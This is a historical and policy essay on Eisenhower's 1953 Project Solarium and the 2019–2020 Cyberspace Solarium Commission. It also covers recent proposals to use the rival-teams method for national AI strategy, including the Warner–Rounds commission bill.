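# Project Solarium as a model for national AI strategy reviews

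## Eisenhower's 1953 exercise and what came of it

Project Solarium was a secret American exercise in the summer of 1953. Three teams of officials, military officers and outside experts each prepared the case for a different strategy toward the Soviet Union, and President Dwight Eisenhower heard all three in one day before he set policy. It comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because some people want a government to hear the best case for each rival AI strategy before choosing one.

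When Eisenhower took office in January 1953 he inherited containment, the policy of stopping the spread of Soviet power without trying to reverse it by force. The diplomat George Kennan had formulated it, and the Truman administration had later attached an urgent and expensive military programme to it in a paper called NSC 68. The bill was still growing. The National Security Council's record of 7 October 1953 has Eisenhower complaining that Truman's people had left a further paper "on our doorstep" asking for about $20 billion in additional spending. (The Council, or NSC, is the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy.)

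The new administration disliked what it had inherited but had not agreed on a replacement. Its election campaign had attacked containment as defeatist and promised "liberation" of the communist countries. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023), a history of the exercise and its reputation, attributes most of that rhetoric to John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state. Eisenhower had gone along with some of it but doubted that it could work.

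### From the sunroom to the War College

Late in the afternoon of 8 May 1953, Eisenhower, Dulles and a few advisers met in the White House solarium, which gave the project its name. Dulles argued that time was running against the United States. He wanted a firm line around the Soviet bloc and active efforts to reverse communist gains. Eisenhower disagreed that time was against the United States, but he called for a study of the alternatives rather than overruling his secretary of state on the spot.

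The next day Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, set the alternatives down in a memorandum. He instructed each team to argue its position as a lawyer prepares a case for court. Team members did not have to believe in the position, but they had to find the strongest argument for it, prepare for attacks on it, and leave the decision to the president. Cutler wanted to avoid the usual practice of sending the president a single paper on which every department had already compromised. In practice the teams bent his rule. Kennan recalled in 1988 that his team could disagree with its assigned position and say so in its report, and Andrew Goodpaster, then an army colonel on the third team, remembered his colleagues softening their assigned position.

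A panel under General James Doolittle wrote the terms of reference, which set out what each team had to argue and assume. Each team had to work out what its policy would cost, whether the economy could support it, how the Soviet leaders and the allies would react, and how much it would raise the risk of general war. The War College lent the teams a logistics adviser and a costing adviser. The staff plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) also included two rehearsals before the panel, with time after the first to fix whatever the panel criticised.

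Eisenhower personally helped choose the members. The staff list of 18 May put Kennan in charge of Task Force A. By July the other two task forces had different chairmen from those the list proposed: Major General James McCormack of the air force led Task Force B and Vice Admiral Richard Conolly led Task Force C. Paul Nitze, the principal author of NSC 68, was on the May list as an ordinary member but dropped out afterward. Robert Bowie, who had run the State Department's planning staff under Eisenhower, and the historian Richard Immerman later wrote that Eisenhower was responsible for Nitze's rejection as head of Task Force A. If they are right, the change came very early, because the May list already had Kennan as chairman.

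The teams worked for about six weeks in the basement of the National War College in Washington, under the name "First National War College Round Table Seminar". Accounts differ on how isolated they were. *Advise the President* (2025), a teaching booklet from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, describes the participants as "sequestered", which is accurate if it means shut off from the rest of Washington. Kennan said that fifty to a hundred people took part and that nobody outside knew about it all summer.

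The teams had contact with each other during the exercise. The May plan called for "frequent plenary sessions" to exchange ideas, and *United States National Security Policy*, part of the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, lists notes from the first session, on 26 June. That is fairly late, so the teams may have had a couple of weeks largely to themselves. Cutler noted in his *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President* that Eisenhower also suggested they go over their presentations together to cut out duplication. The reports reflect this contact. Task Force B wrote that it could accept many of the other two teams' concrete recommendations, and Task Force C endorsed Task Force A's view of what the economy could stand.

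The teams presented on Thursday 16 July, starting at 8:30 a.m. Cutler gave each team two hours and held all questions until the end, because Eisenhower feared they would take time from the later presentations. The audience included the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of central intelligence.

### The three cases

James Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953) is the fullest short account of what the teams argued. NSC staff wrote its summaries, and representatives of each team approved them.

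Task Force A was assigned to defend existing policy on the premise that if the free world stayed strong for some years, Soviet power would decline until it was no longer a threat. Kennan's team also hoped to shrink Soviet control over Eastern Europe, partly by negotiation. Its boldest proposal was a reunified and sovereign Germany, with foreign troops either withdrawn or confined to enclaves that could be supplied by sea. Meanwhile, the United States would rearm West Germany outside NATO. The team also asked the government to consider announcing that it would feel free to use atomic weapons against local aggression. It estimated the long-run cost at not much less than $40 billion a year, thought the country could afford that for ten years or more, and recommended keeping taxes where they were or raising them.

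McCormack's team, Task Force B, proposed a simpler policy in which the United States would announce that any advance by Soviet bloc forces across a stated line meant general war, fought with its full power. The team looked for a shorter line that enclosed only the essential countries but could not find one without giving up important bases or industry, so it drew the line along the existing borders of the Soviet bloc. If local communists seized power in a country on the Western side, Washington would keep its freedom to respond as it saw fit. The line seems clear enough on the map, although the historian H.W. Brands later complained that the team never defined it clearly. The team did leave the trigger for war vague. It had to be more than a "trifling border incident", and the president and the public had to be able to recognise it clearly as aggression.

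Task Force B gave no annual figure in the summary. It argued that its policy would cost less than any alternative that accepted small wars on the periphery, "by the amount those wars cost". It left out the cost of a general war, reasoning that all three policies were meant to prevent one. This omission favored Task Force B's policy, which threatened general war in response to every crossing of the line.

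Conolly's team, Task Force C, thought time was working against the United States and that within about five years the Soviet Union would be able to deal the country a destructive blow. It proposed rollback, the active reduction of Soviet power where it was already established. Existing policy was to reduce Soviet power "without unduly risking a general war". Task Force C proposed only to avoid initiating one, a much looser limit. Its plan included a large expansion of covert operations, a ban on the American Communist Party, a blockade of China, and the capture of the island of Hainan by Chinese Nationalist forces. If the fighting in Korea continued, the United States would use atomic weapons there. The team expected the allies to object, so it proposed that Washington reveal the full plan to them only gradually, as it succeeded.

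This was the expensive option, costing about $60 billion in each of fiscal years 1954 and 1955 and falling below $45 billion by 1958. The team claimed that it would be the cheapest in the long run because it alone would end the Cold War, but that estimate depends entirely on the policy working.

None of the teams thought money was the binding limit. Task Force B said it agreed with the others that the limit was the country's capacity to produce, and that national bankruptcy was not the danger. Eisenhower disagreed, which matters to the debate over how much of his eventual strategy came from the exercise.

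Immerman found that an early version of the project included a fourth case, preventive war, possibly with an American nuclear first strike, which would have gone to a "Task Force D". The planners quietly dropped it, but Task Force B considered the idea anyway and rejected it. The Cold War historian Melvyn Leffler has pointed out that nobody was assigned to argue for the other extreme, an early relaxation of tensions with Moscow.

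### What Eisenhower made of them

Eisenhower spoke after the questions on 16 July, and Cutler's note, attached to the National Security Council's minutes (1953), lists his points. He said he had never attended a better staff presentation, and that the similarities between the three cases mattered more than the differences. He warned that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, since no individual freedom would survive it, and he asked what the United States would do with Russia if it won. He also said that the allies had to be persuaded, because the forward bases stood on their territory. Finally, he warned that a government that asks a free people for more than they want to give, over many years, has to use more and more controls to get it, until it becomes a "garrison state".

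Eisenhower applied three tests: the risk of general war, the support of allies, and cost, which he saw as a matter of liberty as much as of budgets. Rollback did badly on all three. The team that argued for it expected the allies to oppose it, admitted that it carried a greater risk of general war, and asked for the most money.

Eisenhower then asked the teams to meet and combine the best features of their proposals into one policy, but they refused. Task Forces A and C in particular told Cutler that after six weeks together they knew they could not agree, that they read Soviet intentions differently, and that any joint paper would be a "watered-down position". Some of them were also tired and had other commitments. When Cutler reported this, Eisenhower "seemed very put out" and left him to resolve it.

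So the merging fell to staff. The Council took up the summaries on 30 July, and a paper of that date, the "Proposed New Basic Concept", reduced the whole thing to five points. The historian William Pickett, who obtained the Solarium files in the 1980s, traced each point to a team:

| Point in the paper of 30 July | Team Pickett traced it to |
|---|---|
| A strong retaliatory force, a mobilisation base and continental defence | A |
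| Strong, self-reliant friendly nations, centred on Japan and Germany | A |
| Foreign aid mainly for regional alliances in the Far East and Western Europe | A |
| Public notice of the areas where a Soviet move would start general war | B |
| Limited aggressive actions against Soviet-dominated areas within the free world | C |

The Planning Board, the NSC's drafting committee, spent the late summer and early autumn turning this into a policy paper, and the Council fought over the draft in October. On 7 October, members argued about money. One side held that the Soviet Union was the threat and that the country had to pay whatever security required. The Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget answered that a weakened economy was a second threat. Dulles said he strongly opposed balancing the budget at the expense of everything else. Later in the meeting, Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said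 the military "ought to be so damned dollar conscious that it hurts". Eisenhower got agreement on a sentence that called for meeting the Soviet threat and, in doing so, avoiding serious weakening of the economy or undermining American values and institutions.

On 29 October the Joint Chiefs tried to change the draft's call for a strong military posture "with emphasis on" the capacity for massive retaliation. They wanted it to read "to include emphasis on", which would have set no clear priority. Eisenhower sided with the drafters. When Cutler asked whether to note the Defense Department's dissent, the president answered "with considerable warmth" that he would not tolerate it, according to the National Security Council's record of the meeting (1953).

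Eisenhower approved the result, NSC 162/2, the next day. The National Security Council's statement of policy (1953) committed the United States to deterring Soviet aggression "at the lowest feasible cost", relying chiefly on a massive atomic capability. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions", a line the Council kept secret. Allies would supply the bases and most of the ground troops for local wars. The Council also called for moving the budget toward balance, after a deficit of $9.4 billion in fiscal 1953, but conceded that it could not yet estimate what its policy would cost. This strategy became known as the New Look.

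The text draws on all the teams' proposals, with containment as its framework. Task Force B's line was reduced to a warning that Washington would give only in particular cases, where one seemed "desirable and feasible". The text also includes a caution, which fits the original proposal rather well, that as general war grew more devastating for both sides, the threat of it would become less usable against local aggression. Very little of rollback survived. The Council judged that no major European satellite could be detached except by war or with Soviet consent, and disclaimed any wish to dictate the Soviet Union's internal system. Even so, Dulles noted on 29 October that nothing in the draft prohibited a move against Albania or Hainan. He accepted this on the understanding that any such plan would come to the Council first.

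### Did the exercise produce the strategy?

The evidence suggests that Project Solarium did shape Eisenhower's national security policy. The cover note to NSC 162/2, which set out that policy, lists among its references the Council's action of 16 July and a memorandum of 23 July headed "Project Solarium". In his 1982 history of containment, John Lewis Gaddis treated the New Look as the product of the exercise. Bowie and Immerman argued in 1998 that Solarium rescued containment, whose future had been uncertain after the 1952 campaign, and made it the framework for the rest of the Cold War. Goodpaster, who became Eisenhower's staff secretary in 1954, said the president had used the exercise to forge "a single controlling idea" for his administration.

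Other evidence conflicts with this account, and some of it comes from the same people. Bowie told a Princeton symposium in 1988 that the exercise produced no policy directly. The Planning Board took everything over, and a separate study by the Joint Chiefs also contributed to NSC 162/2. In their book, he and Immerman wrote that Solarium was meant to start the design of a strategy and leave the issues open. Historians also disagree about which team won. Kennan said in his memoirs that the president had approved his team's concept. Brands and Campbell Craig both thought Task Force B contributed most.

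The New Look's emphasis on economy is the part hardest to trace to the exercise at the War College. The New Look is largely a strategy for deterring the Soviet Union at a cost the country could sustain, but all three teams had said the country could afford more. The pressure for economy came from Eisenhower and his Treasury and Budget officials, and it predated the exercise. The National Security Council (1953) had met outside consultants on 31 March to discuss security policy in relation to its cost. Immerman goes further and argues that Eisenhower "stacked the deck", choosing Kennan because he wanted Kennan's answer and placing Goodpaster on Task Force C to moderate it. Hudson calls the evidence for this circumstantial, though Goodpaster also said he was put on the task force for that reason.

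If Eisenhower already knew roughly what he wanted, the exercise may have been mainly for the benefit of his officials. Kennan thought its chief use was to clarify the new administration's general outlook and to prod the bureaucracy into reexamining its work. Bowie thought Eisenhower wanted his officials to hear the arguments and then hear him say, "This is the way it's going to be." Bowie's view is plausible for rollback, which had few defenders left by October. It is less convincing for the rest of the policy, since the same officials were still fighting over the budget three months after the exercise, and the Joint Chiefs were contesting the central military priority the day before Eisenhower signed the policy.

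The best-known story about the exercise is also only partly confirmed. In it, Eisenhower rises on 16 July, sums up for up to 45 minutes without notes, and shows his "intellectual ascendancy over every man in the room". The phrase is credited to Kennan, but the earliest source Hudson found is Goodpaster, who attributed it to Kennan in 1980. Kennan did not object when Goodpaster repeated it in his presence in 1988. No full record of the discussion has turned up. Cutler's note confirms that Eisenhower spoke and what he spoke about, and it also records that the teams turned down his request that same day.

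Much of Solarium's reputation developed after the exercise. In March 1956, *Fortune* described the meeting in the solarium, the three options and the weeks at the War College, though it mistakenly named Doolittle as a team leader. Some accounts are therefore wrong that the public knew nothing of the project for decades. Glenn Snyder used the article in a scholarly study in 1962, and Cutler and Kennan both mentioned the project in their memoirs, but hardly anyone took notice. Eisenhower left it out of his own memoirs, and the Kennedy administration, which considered his NSC cumbersome, dismantled most of its machinery.

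That changed when the government declassified the files in the mid-1980s. Historians were by then revising their low opinion of Eisenhower, and the documents fit their new picture of an active president who concealed his role. Policy writers took up the praise, especially after Iraq and Afghanistan, when many people complained that Washington could no longer plan. In 2008 Michèle Flournoy and Shawn Brimley called for a new Project Solarium. Among the dissenters, Ionut Popescu pointed out in 2017 that defence costs kept climbing, which Eisenhower had set out to prevent.

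Eisenhower never repeated the exercise, and as far as Hudson could establish, no later president has tried it. Army sergeants have imitated it in conferences, and so has Congress, which named its cyberspace commission after Solarium.

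## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2019–2020

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was a temporary panel of legislators, officials and outside experts that worked out how the United States should defend itself against serious cyberattacks. Congress modelled it on Eisenhower's Project Solarium, borrowing the name and the practice of giving rival strategies to separate teams. Congress created the commission in section 1652 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), an annual act authorising military spending, which became law on 13 August 2018.

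Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska had made the case on the Senate floor two months earlier. In *National Defense Authorization Bill*, Sasse (2018) complained that after thirty years of computer attacks the country still had no doctrine for responding to them and that "no one is really in charge". He thought the 1953 exercise had worked because it was urgent and focused, and he wanted the new commission to deliver a plan by 1 September 2019. The commission published its report on 11 March 2020, about six months after that deadline.

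The Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) lists the three options Congress named in the law: deterrence, international norms (shared rules about what states may do to each other's networks), and persistent engagement, in which American operators stay in constant contact with hostile hackers to disrupt them. The commission could also consider other options, and it had authority to spend $4 million. It had to weigh the costs and benefits of its options and could subpoena witnesses, according to the legal summary *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA*.

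Congress also told the commission to "develop a consensus on a strategic approach", an odd instruction for a body modelled on Project Solarium. Cutler had tried to keep compromise out of the 1953 cases, but this commission had to hear rival cases and then agree.

The commission had fourteen members. Four were serving legislators, one from the majority and one from the minority in each chamber. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, a Republican, were co-chairs. The other two were Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat. Four more members came from the executive branch: the deputy secretary of defence, the director of the FBI, and senior officials from homeland security and intelligence. The six members from outside government included Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the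 National Security Agency, and Tom Fanning, the chief executive of the electric utility Southern Company.

In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Findings and Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020), King testified that the commission had met more than thirty times, with 90 percent attendance. He said he still did not know the party affiliations of the ten members from outside Congress. The executive-branch members took part throughout but, on legal advice, abstained from approving the final report.

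### Three teams and a panel of judges

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) describes how the commission assigned a different strategy to each of three task forces. One was assigned a strategy of disrupting and penalising attackers, and another a strategy of denial and defence. The third was assigned what the commission called entanglement, which uses shared rules and mutual dependence to give states a reason for restraint.

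The teams spent five months on research, including more than 300 sessions with people from industry, government and universities. Each team then wrote a report with its own account of the problem and its own "theory of victory". The teams revised their reports after criticism from red teams, outside reviewers whose job is to attack a plan. This review served much the same purpose as the rehearsals before Doolittle's panel in 1953.

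On 25 October 2019 the teams presented their strategies at Fort McNair, the Washington army post where the 1953 teams had worked. The organisers had prepared scenarios in which attackers used cyber operations against an imaginary country and its allies, hitting political institutions, armed forces, arms manufacturers, banks and infrastructure. Each team had to explain how it would respond to these attacks under its strategy, while commissioners and red-team members questioned it. The 1953 exercise had nothing quite like this, and it looks like an improvement, because a strategy can seem complete on paper and still be of little use in a crisis.

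Afterwards the commissioners formally assessed each strategy and its recommendations, and the staff tabulated the assessments and used the results to refine the proposals. The contest was therefore judged by a panel that, unlike Eisenhower, could not make its choice into policy. The judges were also less detached than he had been, because senior members of the commission's staff led the task forces and commissioners sat in on some of the research sessions.

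### Layered cyber deterrence

The commission kept all three strategies and called the combination layered cyber deterrence. It used "deterrence" in the ordinary sense of persuading someone that an action will do them more harm than good. Each layer corresponds to one task force's assignment.

The outer layer, "shape behavior", is the norms strategy. The United States would build a coalition of allies that agreed on rules for cyberspace and jointly punished violations with sanctions, prosecutions and diplomatic pressure. The commission recommended a new State Department bureau, under an assistant secretary, to lead this work. Lee, who was on the commission's staff, reported in *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission on Norms* that the idea came from the team assigned to norms.

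The middle layer, "deny benefits", is meant to make attacks less rewarding by making networks harder to break into and quicker to restore. Companies own most of these networks, so much of this layer concerns their cooperation with the government. The commission recommended a "Continuity of the Economy" plan for restarting critical industries after a nationwide attack, modeled on Cold War planning to keep the government running after a nuclear strike.

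The inner layer, "impose costs", covers retaliation and disruption. It builds on "defend forward", a 2018 Pentagon doctrine under which American forces track and disrupt hostile operations at their source instead of waiting for an attack. The commission wanted to extend the doctrine beyond military operations to sanctions, law enforcement and diplomacy. It also asked the Pentagon to assess whether the Cyber Mission Force, the military's cyber units, was large enough for its growing workload.

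The commission made a reorganisation of the government the foundation for all three layers. As part of this, it made its best-known proposal, a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director in the White House who would advise the president and coordinate the many agencies that share responsibility for cybersecurity.

Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the August 2020 hearing, summed up the strategy as "a combination of all three" options that Congress had asked the commission to study. The commission combined them because it argued that norms would not take hold unless the United States and its allies were willing to penalize those who broke them, and because it thought different attackers respond to different pressures. Damage to its reputation may restrain a government more than a criminal gang, because a gang has little reputation to protect. The commission considered denial especially important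 against criminals and extremists. In their joint statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, King, Gallagher and Inglis called the layers "interlocking and mutually reinforcing" and added that no action would stop every hack.

The obvious objection is that the Solarium method is supposed to force a choice, and a strategy that includes every team's answer avoids making one. Risky Business' *Deterrence in cyberspace isn't working. What next?* comes close to this complaint, describing the strategy as wedged between the Pentagon's "defend forward" and Cyber Command's "persistent engagement", with a name that "almost sounds apologetic" and nothing a president could easily put into a sentence. A choice also matters in practice, because officials need to know which layer to cut when money runs short.

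The commission chose to give denial priority over the other forms of deterrence. It also ruled out threatening retaliation in kind, in which the United States would answer an attack on its power grid or water supply with a cyberattack on the other country's. Senator Joe Manchin objected at the hearing that nuclear deterrence had rested on retaliation in kind since the Second World War, and he doubted that a threat to disable hackers' computers would frighten anyone planning a major attack. The commission failed to make a choice on encryption. Members could not agree on whether the police should have guaranteed access to encrypted devices, so they settled for a statement of principles.

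Hudson notes that the result looked like a combination of the teams' work, as the original Solarium's had. That precedent only partly supports the commission, because Eisenhower dropped nearly all of rollback and imposed a cost limit that none of his teams had wanted. His teams also disagreed about facts, such as whether time was working for or against the United States. The cyber strategies mostly compete for money and attention, since a government can patch its computers and sanction foreign hackers at the same time. The objection therefore seems stronger against the contest's design than against its result. Separate teams probably developed each strategy more fully than a single staff would have, but it is hard to imagine the commission recommending only norms.

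### What Congress enacted

Hudson quotes a critic who contrasted the commission's audience, a "fractious Congress", with the experienced president who heard the original teams. Having Congress as the audience probably made it harder to set a single direction, but it helped a great deal in passing laws.

The commission treated Congress as its "customer", and its staff turned more than fifty recommendations into draft bills. Manchin thought this was the main reason for its success. Drafting a bill forces people to think an idea through, he said, and without the drafts much of the commission's work might already have been "collecting dust". The legislators on the commission then took the proposals to their colleagues. King sat on the Senate committee that wrote the defence bill. The committee included eleven of the recommendations in its version, and senators later added more on the floor. Many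 proposals fell under the jurisdiction of several committees, which Manchin called extremely hard to manage. He credited King and Gallagher with knowing how to do it.

The defence act for fiscal year 2021 contained 26 of the recommendations, which the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) listed in a December 2020 press release. Third Way's *The Militarization of Cyberspace?*, an outside analysis, found that the commission's proposals made up 26 percent of the act's cyber provisions. The enacted proposals included the Continuity of the Economy plan and the power for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency responsible for cyber defence, to search federal networks for intruders.

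The National Cyber Director was the hardest recommendation to get through Congress. The Trump administration disliked the idea. The House bill created the office, but the Senate bill provided only for an independent study of it. Rounds and Manchin had wanted the proposal polished, and King and Gallagher spent a couple of months reworking it. They raised the planned staff from 50 to between 75 and 100 and won the endorsement of the US Chamber of Commerce. Rounds then helped get the office into the final act as section 1752.

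The total of 26 slightly overstates the commission's success. Eleven of the provisions order a report, review or assessment, and another extends the life of the commission. In some of these, Congress weakened the original proposal. For example, the commission wanted to require military contractors to join a programme for sharing threat intelligence, but the act instead told the Pentagon to assess whether such a programme was feasible. The commission also proposed a single cybersecurity committee in each chamber to replace several overlapping ones, but neither chamber has shown any interest in the change.

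### Adoption and security

The same act extended the commission to December 2021, removed its executive-branch members and required it to report each year on the status of its recommendations. A successor project, CSC 2.0, continued the reports at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The fifth, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma 2025), counted about 35 percent of the 82 original recommendations as fully implemented, down from 48 percent a year earlier, a fall from 39 recommendations to 29.

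| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% | 43.9% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% |

CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* incorrectly reported that the percentages fell in every category. The two middle categories grew, presumably because some of the demoted recommendations were moved into them.

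Ma blames cuts to programmes and staff, the lack of stable leadership at important agencies, and the turnover that comes with a new president. The White House had proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly 17 percent and its workforce by about a third. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced the closure of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which the commission had wanted to strengthen. The administration also abolished the council that had given companies a legal framework for sharing information with the government, and some companies became more guarded as a result. A State Department reorganisation scattered the staff of its cyber bureau, which Congress had written into law in 2022.

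The scoring is fairly loose. A recommendation counts as implemented if Congress has passed it, the president has ordered it or someone has taken "other definitive action". "Nearing implementation" covers partial measures and bills with a clear path to approval, and "on track" can mean just that officials are considering a proposal. On a literal reading, a recommendation that Congress had passed into law would stay in the top category unless the law was repealed, so the scorers must also be judging whether offices and programmes still work as intended. That is sensible, but it leaves a good deal to their discretion.

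CSC 2.0 is also scoring its own side's work, since it campaigns for the recommendations as well as tracking them. King and Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, signed the report's opening summary. It is hard to say which way this would push the scores, because a high score reflects well on the commission and a low one supports the case for more money and authority.

None of these figures measures security. A recommendation can reach the top category without preventing any attacks, and Ma counts some government actions as evidence of the strategy's influence because they fit the framework, even when they did not come directly from a recommendation. The evidence that security has improved is thin. Ma credits Congress and the White House with making the country more resilient, citing stronger institutions and closer cooperation with companies. The closest thing to an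 operational result is that American agencies and their allies have taken down botnets, networks of hijacked computers, before they could reach American systems. But Ma concedes that attacks continue and concludes that the attackers do not face serious enough consequences.

The absence of a catastrophic attack is also weak evidence that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's strategy worked. King told the Senate in August 2020, before the strategy had been carried out, that the country had so far avoided such an attack "probably because of the deterrents that we already have in place". The commission had warned that successful deterrence is hard to measure, because success means that no attack happens, and the would-be attacker may have had other reasons to hold back. It asked Congress to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect better data.

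There were also reasons to doubt that deterrence would work as well in cyberspace as it had against the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* notes that deterrence has traditionally relied on a few known adversaries with expensive weapons and a record of consequences for breaking the rules. In cyberspace, the tools are cheap, there are many potential attackers, and the response to an attack is uncertain. Even so, continuing attacks do not prove that the strategy failed. Ma thinks technology has been changing faster than the government's efforts to secure it, so the number of attacks might have risen further without the commission's reforms.

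## Proposals to use the model for AI

Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI version of the 1953 exercise that states the question, assigns a team to each competing strategy and names the person who will decide. The closest proposal in Congress is a bill for an AI commission, which its sponsor compared to the cyber commission. Many rival AI strategies exist, but their supporters have argued for them in separate papers rather than in front of a president.

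Many of these strategies concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive work. Some writers define it more strictly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of how the US government might take direct control of AGI development, uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. If a government plans to act when AGI arrives, officials using different definitions could disagree about whether it has arrived. Superintelligence usually means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

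### Calls for a new Solarium

The most detailed recent case for reviving the method comes from Britain and concerns government strategy in general. In *Project Solarium* (2025), Smith, Clayton and Bray, three civil servants who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, argue that a modernised version should become a core part of how Britain makes national strategy. They think governments examine too few alternatives, and too shallowly, so officials continue existing policy by default.

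They recommend trying the method first on a couple of policy problems. Their suggestions include public health and mass migration caused by climate change, but not AI. They leave open whether the authority to decide should come from Parliament, the Cabinet or the prime minister. They say governments have rarely tried the method, and besides the cyber commission they mention only very limited use in Britain's foreign and defence ministries.

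*America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, from the think tank RAND, calls on policymakers to assess and debate the merits of competing AI strategies, because nobody can know how the technology will develop or change national security. This proposal is close to the Solarium model but does not include a Solarium-style exercise.

### The Warner–Rounds commission

On 11 March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a cybersecurity conference in New York that he and Senator Mike Rounds would propose an AI commission later that day. He likened it to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, according to *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (Rundle, 2026). Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had chaired the Senate hearing on the Solarium commission's report.

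Rundle did not name the bill, but it was almost certainly the Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026, which Warner and Rounds introduced in the Senate that same day.

The senators described a broader problem than their bill addresses. The Pentagon had just designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove limits on the military use of its models. Warner told the conference that AI raised questions that were "in certain cases almost existential", and Rounds talked about the morality and legality of autonomous weapons.

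The bill, however, asks for recommendations on the economic effects of AI adoption. The commission would study worker training, schools, the social safety net, and subjects such as energy demand, manufacturing and self-driving vehicles. It would also study robots in government, except in the Department of Defense. Its list of duties does not include AGI or the risk of losing control of AI systems.

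The membership closely follows the cyber commission's. Like that commission, it would have four legislators, six outside experts and four executive-branch officials, who would be the deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the treasury. Each of the four party leaders in Congress would appoint one legislator and fill their remaining places with outside experts. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* mistakenly describes all ten of these appointees as members of Congress. The executive-branch officials would have no vote, so they would not have to abstain at the end as their counterparts on the cyber commission did.

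The bill would also bar anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's duties from serving on it. Under a strict reading, this could exclude people who work for AI companies, although the cyber commission included the head of an electric utility.

The bill does not provide for competing teams. In 2018 Congress named three strategies for the cyber commission to consider, but Warner and Rounds list subjects to study. Their commission could set up smaller panels and give each one a rival strategy. It seems more likely to divide the subjects among them, because the bill repeatedly asks for "consensus" recommendations. A majority of the members voting would be enough to adopt a recommendation. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would appoint six of the ten voting members, so a party that controlled both chambers could outvote the other.

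The timetable is tight for the work involved. Congressional leaders would have 45 days to appoint the commission's members. Within seven months of enactment, the commission would have to estimate how AI will change employment in each industry after five and ten years, state its confidence in those estimates, and forecast federal revenue. The final report would be due after 13 months. Four cabinet secretaries would then have 60 days to send Congress their own assessments of it, which would at least record any disagreement.

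Google, IBM and other companies support the bill, as do several think tanks and universities. A House version followed in April. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, announced it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House version was still in committee in June (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). Both versions will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

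Warner's comparison therefore fits the commission's membership and its job of preparing legislation. It does not fit the contest between strategies.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2021) in the same defence act as the cyber commission, but the AI commission divided its work by subject and did not assign rival strategies to teams. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that grew out of the AI commission, recalled in *Offset X Evolved* (2025) the commission's warning that AI and renewed great-power competition would together test American military superiority.

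A more recent proposal comes closer to the main strategic questions but does not mention Solarium. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), published on 23 October, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, called for a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. She cited as precedents the 9/11 Commission and the Aspin–Brown Commission, which reconsidered the role of American intelligence after the Cold War.

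Baird's commission would work out what the federal government should do, what AI developers and their customers should be responsible for, and how companies and governments should share information about risks. It would also consider international agreements, including with China. She wants its members to include AI developers, whom the Warner–Rounds bill might exclude.

Like Warner and Rounds, Baird wants a commission to build consensus. She thinks the argument over whether government should act ought to be over, because the people building AI are asking for regulation. She may be right, but then nobody on her commission would have the job of arguing for light regulation. A Solarium exercise could assign that case to one team.

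### Rival strategies

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), written by Michael Mazarr and Anca Agachi for RAND, has done the most to lay out the alternatives side by side. Mazarr and Agachi surveyed existing AI strategy documents and developed six archetypal strategies for the United States. They think current plans concentrate on the technology and neglect the larger upheaval it will cause in the economy, in government and in the balance of power between countries. The archetypes are a natural starting point for assigning teams in a Solarium-style contest, but Mazarr and Agachi did not hold one. They finish with "no-regret" steps that a government could take as the foundation of a comprehensive strategy.

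Other writers have committed to one strategy, and they disagree most clearly about whether the United States should race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China called for a government programme to race to AGI. SCSP took the same side in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, which proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project. The memo does recommend strategy teams, but they would support the race rather than question it.

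In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a race for dominance to provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on AI and founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), so two opposing strategies came from much the same circle within months of each other.

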